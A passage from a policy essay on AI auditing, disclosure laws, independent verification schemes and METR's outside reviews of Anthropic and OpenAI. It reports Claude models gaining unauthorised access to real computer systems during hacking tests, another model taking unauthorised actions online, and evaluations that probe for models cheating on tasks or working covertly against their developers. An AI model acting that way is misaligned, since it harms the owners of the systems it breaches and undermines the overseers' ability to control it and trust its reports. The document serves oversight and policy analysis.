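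Scorecards may have more influence on legislators. Wan and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress incorporated parts of the 2023 Index in their transparency requirements. They run the Index and are describing their own influence, but such influence is plausible because a list of 100 specific disclosures is a useful starting point for drafting a law. A company with a low score could then face new disclosure requirements years later, as could every competitor that scored well.

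### Which AI audits had consequences

Birhane, Steed and colleagues surveyed the field more widely in *AI auditing* (2024). They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and looked at selected work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They define an audit as any independent assessment intended to hold someone accountable, so their survey includes tests done without inside access.

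Researchers found that only some of the audits they studied led to consequences, and that journalists' work had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup preceded a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against an algorithm that had cut benefits for disabled people in Idaho, and the British group Foxglove helped to overturn an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

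Academic audits usually had no clear effect, though *Gender Shades* was one of the exceptions. The effects of consultants' audits were also mostly unclear, partly because clients kept the work private. HireVue dropped facial analysis around the time of ORCAA's audit, but a privacy group had already filed a complaint with the FTC.

The survey cannot show how often each kind of audit succeeds. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic studies, but outside academia they picked prominent organisations, which are prominent partly because of their successes. They also counted media coverage as an impact. Academic work may take years to have an impact.

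The individual cases are more informative than the ranking. In most of them, a court, regulator, prosecutor or someone else with legal power acted on the finding. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that audits have more impact when they name a target and make specific demands. They criticise ORCAA's audit of HireVue as too general to support an allegation or a demand for repair.

### Narrow tests and broad grades

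The face tests led to repairs, while the Transparency Index led mainly to more reporting, at least for a year. One reason is that a company could raise its transparency score by writing a report, but could not lower its error rate for darker-skinned women by describing its software better. The Index was designed to increase disclosure, so more reporting is a success on its own terms. It becomes a problem only when readers take a high score as evidence that a company is safe.

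But a narrow test may not always work so well, because the fault that *Gender Shades* found was unusually easy to fix. The companies could collect more varied photographs and retrain their software, which gave them a more accurate product that they could sell to more people. Many of the disclosures scored in the Transparency Index have no such benefit. A developer that lists its sources of training data may help competitors and invite copyright lawsuits. To find out how much pressure a public test can exert, researchers would need one that called for an expensive change, such as delaying a model or giving up a profitable feature. None of the face tests called for such a change. Some companies later gave up sales to the police, but they acted during a national protest movement, so the tests may not have been the reason.

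One advantage of broad scorecards is that they can draw attention to questions nobody has thought to test. In 2025, for example, Wan and colleagues found that no developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its models. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a good result may mean little. The finding suggests a narrow test that outsiders could run and repeat.

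Public tests could be more informative if they kept the same core questions in every edition, so that scores remain comparable, and added a few unannounced ones. Scorecards could separate points earned by changing a practice from points earned by describing an existing one. The 2024 Transparency Index came close to this by counting newly disclosed information. Without that count, its 21-point rise would have looked much more like a change in companies' behavior.

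## Laws that require audits or reward certificates

Companies that disliked the Transparency Index could stop preparing reports for it, as several did. A law can remove that choice by requiring companies to be audited and the results to be published, or it can keep audits voluntary and reward companies that volunteer. Lawmakers have required both audits and publication for hiring software and social media, and several recent proposals for frontier AI add a reward.

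### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of software that scores or ranks job applicants, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the software favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require an employer with a low ratio to change or drop the software, so most of the pressure to improve must come from people who read the audit.

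For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports from 391 employers. The students found reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the notices the law requires for applicants from only 13.

The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test, and they do not have to disclose their decision. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may consider its software exempt, or may be breaking the law. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and then decided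 that the software was exempt.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because finding no audit doesn't show whether an employer complied. The law made publication compulsory but let employers decide whether it applied to them, so job applicants could infer no more from a missing audit than if disclosure had been voluntary. The researchers suggest that this discretion may also explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

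The city did little to find out which employers were silent for bad reasons. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints. It had received only two, unsurprisingly, since applicants seldom know that software has scored them. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

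Even the published audits are hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, explains that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say the law has unresolved problems, including the reliability of the data and the demographic groups covered. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in audits continuing but little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses.

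### Audits of large platforms in Europe

Unlike New York's law, the European Union's Digital Services Act makes it clear which companies must have an audit report. The European Commission publicly designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its obligations under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and explaining how it recommends content.

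The auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative for each obligation. If the overall result is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and this response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information, but regulators get the full version and the reasons for each removal. Auditors cannot tie their fees to the result or have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

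The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful than the overall opinion, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 40 obligations and a 95% chance of satisfying the auditor on each. If the chances are independent, it has a 13% chance of passing all of them. A fairly careful platform would then usually get the same overall opinion as a careless one.

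The platform's response is a better feature, which most of the schemes in earlier sections lack. A reader can compare the auditor's recommendations with the platform's promises, then check those promises against the next year's audit. But a promise doesn't show that the platform has fixed the problem, and the platform may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The investigation did not start with an audit, as the Commission opened it in December 2023, almost a year before platforms published their first audits. Published audits might still help officials decide what to investigate next, as bad peer reviews helped the PCAOB choose which audit firms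 to inspect first.

### What frontier developers must publish now

Laws for frontier developers mostly require them to describe their own work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must state in the report how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use any. They also send the state unpublished summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

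SB 53 gives published documents some legal force. The state can fine developers that make false statements about catastrophic risk or fail to follow their own frameworks, up to $1 million per violation. An outsider who noticed that a company had skipped a promised test could pass the evidence to the attorney general. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise less in their next frameworks.

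New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Illinois has also passed a law. All three states make developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, which is more outside checking than California asks for. However, companies send the full safety framework and the detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

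### How independent verification would work

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want outsiders to decide whether a developer is safe enough, instead of leaving developers to grade themselves. The model has roughly six steps:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence by explaining how they would measure those outcomes and avoid conflicts of interest.
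3. The government licenses several of them, which compete for clients.
4. A developer hires one, voluntarily in some versions and compulsorily in others.
5. The IVO tests the models, examines the company and asks for corrections. If it is satisfied, it verifies the developer and continues to monitor it.
6. The developer gets a signal it can show to customers and, in many versions, some protection in court. An IVO that does its job badly can lose its licence.

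The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in AI Frontiers. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep their methods current. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, proposed a version in which developers who opt in are protected from lawsuits over harm from users misusing their models.

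Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and property damage. It also says IVOs must test the models themselves, not just confirm that developers do what they claim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, covers only procedures.

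Certification can give a developer stronger or weaker protection in court. Suppose a model contributes to an accident and the victim sues the developer for carelessness. If certification brings immunity, the victim loses even if the developer was careless. Fathom prefers a rebuttable presumption, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. The court would then assume that a verified developer had met a heightened standard of care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the weakest form, the developer may show the certificate to the court, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

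Stronger legal protection attracts more developers but also makes a lenient IVO more valuable to them. If a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over several years and a certificate would halve that, the certificate is worth up to $50 million even if the developer changes nothing. If an IVO refused to issue it, the developer would have a strong reason to try another IVO. Keeping the IVO's full report secret makes this worse, because a victim who has seen only the certificate may not know what the IVO criticised, although a court might order the developer to hand over the report.

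### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, gives developers no such reward. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in early September. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

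The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two different checks. The financial thresholds apply to the previous three years taken together.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
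| Who does it | A competent third party chosen by the developer | A licensed IVO chosen by the developer |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| What the public sees within 30 days | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

The public would therefore see findings as well as a certificate, under rules that come close to requiring unconditional publication. The IVO must send each regular report to the Commerce Department at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not suppress it. The published version must explain any redactions, and state or federal officials can ask the department to review a redaction that looks too broad. The report must also describe any limits on the IVO's access.

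The bill does not expressly require anyone to publish two kinds of IVO finding. The first is a discovery that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The IVO must report this to the department and the developer within a week, but readers might go on trusting the old report until the next one comes out. The second is the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's planned repairs are adequate, so the public would learn about the fault but perhaps not about a poor repair. The PCAOB's rule is almost the reverse, because it keeps a criticism sealed if the firm addresses it.

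A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing an assessment, denying access or failing to publish. The bill does not list ignoring a recommendation as a violation, though the department's rules might require some corrections. For many faults, pressure to make repairs would therefore still depend on readers of the published findings. But an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the maximum fine for defying such an order as $10 million a day.

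The IVO accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a developer that expected its model to cure diseases could use those benefits to justify a risk that an IVO would reject in a less useful model. Two honest IVOs could also reach very different estimates of the benefits and the risk, which would help a developer looking for a lenient one.

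Under the bill, if a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO would owe them nothing. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to assess models whose failure could bankrupt them. But most certifiers already face no financial penalty for careless assessments, and the bill removes that penalty for IVOs too.

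The department must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified fails the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the fault, recommended an adequate repair and been ignored. This is a clever rule, since an IVO protects itself by writing down its criticisms. But it might also encourage an IVO to criticise almost everything, which would make the serious faults harder for readers to pick out.

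Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing IVOs instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. One drawback of that approach is that the bill bans new state requirements for auditing, transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, so states could not add stricter audits if IVOs proved weak. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

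### Connecticut and California

Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme for IVOs, but it has not begun. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed the programme into law as part of a broad AI bill. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) contains the later text of the pilot, which takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. The state may approve up to five IVOs, and developers take part voluntarily.

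Connecticut gives a certificate the weakest of the three kinds of protection in court. A verified developer may use it as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or damaged property, but only if the IVO's approved programme covered that kind of harm. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. A certificate is therefore worth less to a company that leaves faults unrepaired, even if the faults never become public.

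The public may well not learn what an IVO finds. The law requires developers to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but it does not expressly require anyone to publish the findings. IVOs report to the state's consumer protection department every year. A developer could probably satisfy the transparency rule by disclosing that it was verified, by whom and for what, which is closer to a certificate than to a published audit.

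The pilot should produce some evidence. The department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, with help from the University of Connecticut, and consider how many companies joined and whether the programme met its targets for reducing harm. But that deadline is only about 15 months after the pilot starts, and companies that volunteer may already be safer than those that don't, as certified workplaces were in Denmark.

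An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. LawAI's essay describes the bill as having failed, but the journalist Khari Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 and describes it as setting standards for IVOs. The shield belonged to the earlier version, so a California certificate may not protect a developer in court. The law also may not make an IVO's findings public.

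Newsom also signed a law creating a register of AI evaluators. It is less useful than the register of commissioned audits discussed earlier, because it does not show which developers hired the evaluators or what the evaluators found. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced developers and what should count as an adequate audit. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a study of IVOs and how to license them, also due in November.

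### Who should choose the verifier

LawAI objects to these schemes mainly because developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that verify them. Few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for IVO assessments, so losing one client over a bad report could cost an IVO a large share of its revenue. Licensing excludes the worst verifiers, but developers can still choose the most lenient of those that are licensed.

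Because of the conflict of interest, Fathom criticises a proposal from OpenAI under which developers would hire their own auditors, and prefers licensed evaluators with rules to keep them financially independent. The FRONTIER Act calls for such rules, but developers would still choose among the licensed IVOs. Fathom also reports that Anthropic has proposed pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against shopping for lenient ones. Paying randomly assigned IVOs from a common fund would resemble the system that worked in Gujarat, but it would end the competition for clients that supporters count on to improve IVOs' methods.

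Supporters also answer that the government would judge IVOs by results. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". This could work for common harms, such as leaks of personal data, where a careless IVO would soon have a worse record than its rivals. It is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose a lax IVO's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing one, and a strict IVO's clients have a 0.1% chance. After five years, 95% of lax IVOs and 99.5% of strict ones would still have a perfect record. The regulator would therefore have to check IVOs' work directly, which the FRONTIER Act lets it do by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Such repeats were routine and random in Gujarat, but under the Act an official would have to decide to order each one.

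LawAI proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. As with AIUC-1, the insurer would lose money if it were too lenient, so it would have a reason to charge more for weak safeguards. If a developer had a 2% chance each year of owing $1 billion in damages, and a repair would halve that chance, the insurer's expected annual cost would fall from $20 million to $10 million. It could then discount the premium by up to $10 million, which would give the developer a reason to make the repair before any harm occurred, even if no one read a report.

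The discount reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. If the accident would cause $50 billion of harm but the policy covered only the first $1 billion, the repair would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but earn a discount of at most $10 million. Insurance also depends on courts making developers pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that, without liability, insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks. A law that required insurance but shielded certified developers from lawsuits would weaken the incentive that the insurance creates.

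Insurers may not be good at judging the risks either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly set prices for risks without making customers reduce them. Frontier AI would be even harder to insure because there are no past catastrophes to base prices on. An insurer could also undercharge for years before a disaster exposed the mistake, much as a lax IVO could keep a perfect record.

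*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer funded by the frontier developers. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Since every member would help pay for another's disaster, each would have a reason to object to a reckless rival, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Developers also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer. But they might agree on standards that were comfortable for all of them, particularly if the fund covered only a small part of the harm they could cause.

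Verification and insurance could be combined. Insurers need someone to inspect developers, and Fathom counts access to insurance among the benefits of being verified. If an insurer hired the IVO, the IVO would work for a company that loses money when a risk goes unnoticed. The public might still learn very little, because the insurer can use the IVO's report to set a premium without publishing the report. A law could require the report to be published, or at least the premium and the amount of cover, so that outsiders could see when an insurer began to consider a developer more dangerous.

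## What happened when outsiders reviewed frontier developers

No government-licensed verifier has yet published a review of a frontier developer. Existing reviews happened because a developer agreed to them, and most of the detailed ones are METR's work on Anthropic. There are too few to calculate an average effect the way researchers did for factories in Gujarat, but we can follow each finding and see who reacted.

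METR relies on donations, though several developers have given it free access to their models. The developers pay it no fees, so it risks losing only that access if it criticises them.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, though the risk was not negligible. It was not required to publish the report, and described it as practice for obligations that its safety framework might create later. It released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it knew what the public version left out.

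METR accepted Anthropic's view of the risk. But it warned that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the version Anthropic had released on 11 February, and the other covered a revised version METR received on 3 March. Anthropic had therefore revised its argument before METR published either review, probably because of METR's comments. METR expected Anthropic to publish the changes and promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. METR also drew on evidence that Anthropic had not selected, from its own tests of how long a software task the model could complete and how readily it cheated.

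The first clearly adverse review came in May 2026, when METR faulted Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, which had covered only 16 people. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

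Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Besides its own tests, METR relied on the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research in the months since its release. This is sensible, but such evidence exists only after people have used a model for some time. A reviewer deciding before release would have had a weaker case for accepting the conclusion.

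It is unclear whether Anthropic published the revised report that METR expected. One version of METR's web page mentions the coming revision, and another omits that sentence. A larger change came in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced a new threshold for the automation of AI research. The company also began to say how much AI was already speeding up its work, a question METR had accused it of missing. METR's criticism may well have contributed. But Anthropic's models had also become more capable, so the company might have had to address the question anyway, and METR could have persuaded it in private.

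None of these reviews seems to have cost Anthropic a customer or led a legislator to act.

### Incidents in the summer of 2026

The public then had a stronger reason to care. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests of their hacking skills, which an outside company had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

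Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, described the changes the company had made in response and its plans for an independent review with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

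Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This is the clearest case so far of outside review changing what a developer knew about its own models. As in financial auditing, the useful work happened before the reviewer, METR, published anything. Anthropic's staff may have searched more carefully because they expected METR to publish its conclusions, but they might have done the same for a confidential review.

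Cotra, who works at METR, notes that after the incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards. None of the companies in the face recognition tests had to accept a delay like this to repair its product. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to slow down whether or not anyone was watching, since their models had broken into other people's computers.

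### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier" and committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedded evaluators.

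Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise even if it gave them very little access and nothing was published. Altman's own pledge was much more specific.

The incidents and rivalry between developers probably explain the timing. Once Anthropic had promised employee-level access, competitors that offered less would have looked secretive. But developers still chose their evaluators. Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. The institute had published an embarrassing finding about an Anthropic model the month before. Nothing shows that Anthropic declined because of the finding, but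 people will always suspect this when a company can turn away an evaluator after a bad result.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company laptops. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, though a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

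Anthropic has no veto, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself.

Five days later, METR published a review under the older, stricter terms. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called it "relatively lightweight". They examined the company's argument about models that might pursue harmful goals of their own, and made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic read a draft.

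Anthropic had a veto over this review and did not use it. The company may have had no objections, or METR may have written with the veto in mind. METR's statement that none of its conclusions changed during the company's check rules out pressure at that stage, but not caution in the first draft.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

From 12 August to 29 October, METR also investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors could advance faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project, interviewing about 15 people at Anthropic and studying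 internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that, on tasks with a clear definition of success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

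The main evidence readers can see is an index that combines many tests of AI capability. On this index, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the estimate was 1.4.

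METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Individual work can also speed up more than overall progress does, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

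METR based its conclusion partly on evidence other than the index, and readers cannot check that evidence. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, presumably because the work had begun in August. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down. Without the details about bottlenecks, outsiders can see that progress has sped up but have little basis for judging whether it will keep speeding up.

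METR was at least able to tell readers how much was missing. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. It also disclosed two facts that a company might have preferred to keep quiet:

- Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable, then dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.
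- A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Like a register of commissioned audits, the first disclosure let the public know that a result was missing. The public would not have known this if METR had been unable to mention the dropped check.

### What Anthropic had told the public

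The most useful finding came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

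The wording matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, meant to give early warning. In a companion review, also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it presented a result too close to call as a fairly confident "not yet". The uncertainty METR describes is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. A threshold gives little protection if the company can decide privately which side a borderline estimate falls on, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed that Anthropic had done this.

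By November there was a stronger case that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cotra wrote that, on a reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's framework, the company had already done so.

### Anthropic's response and Parliament's request

On the day of publication, AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

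Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wished it had redacted less. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) shows that in September it was already planning to ask developers whether the law should require safety tests before release.

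Anthropic refused on 4 December to release the missing information. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious, but that the information was commercially very sensitive and could help other developers to accelerate. White conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

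Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Publication clearly caused this exchange. Byrne knew there was something to ask for because METR had been free to say that Anthropic had removed it. It is doubtful that the request will put much pressure on Anthropic, because House of Commons committees can demand documents but have few means of enforcing the demand, especially against a company based abroad. A congressional subpoena would be harder to refuse.

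It is harder to say whether the assessment changed how Anthropic develops its models. On 30 November David Reed, a Conservative MP, submitted a written question that referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The record, UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), does not give a reason for the pause. The minister Chris Elmore replied by describing the government's contacts with the United States and its testing of models, but did not discuss Anthropic's decision. Early in December Amodei published an essay proposing principles for AI legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

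Both events followed METR's assessment, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been calling for a slower pace since September. Anthropic had also supplied the data, so it learned little from the report except how an outsider read them. Above all, the finding may not have been bad for business. Customers and investors could welcome the news that a company's products were improving twice as fast as before, and the finding supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. There is no sign that customers reacted against it. A finding that embarrassed the company in front of customers would be a much better test of whether published findings create pressure to improve.

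### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that will each examine a different question. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, and has access to versions of the model saved during training and to records of what the model did.

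Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

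OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask for a delay in publication.

The rule on staff statements is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer said that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, and no document recorded this, Apollo could report it only if OpenAI signed a statement confirming it. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, and an honest company might reasonably want it. But interviews are most valuable where practice differs from the documents, and in those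 cases OpenAI can block a finding by declining to confirm it.

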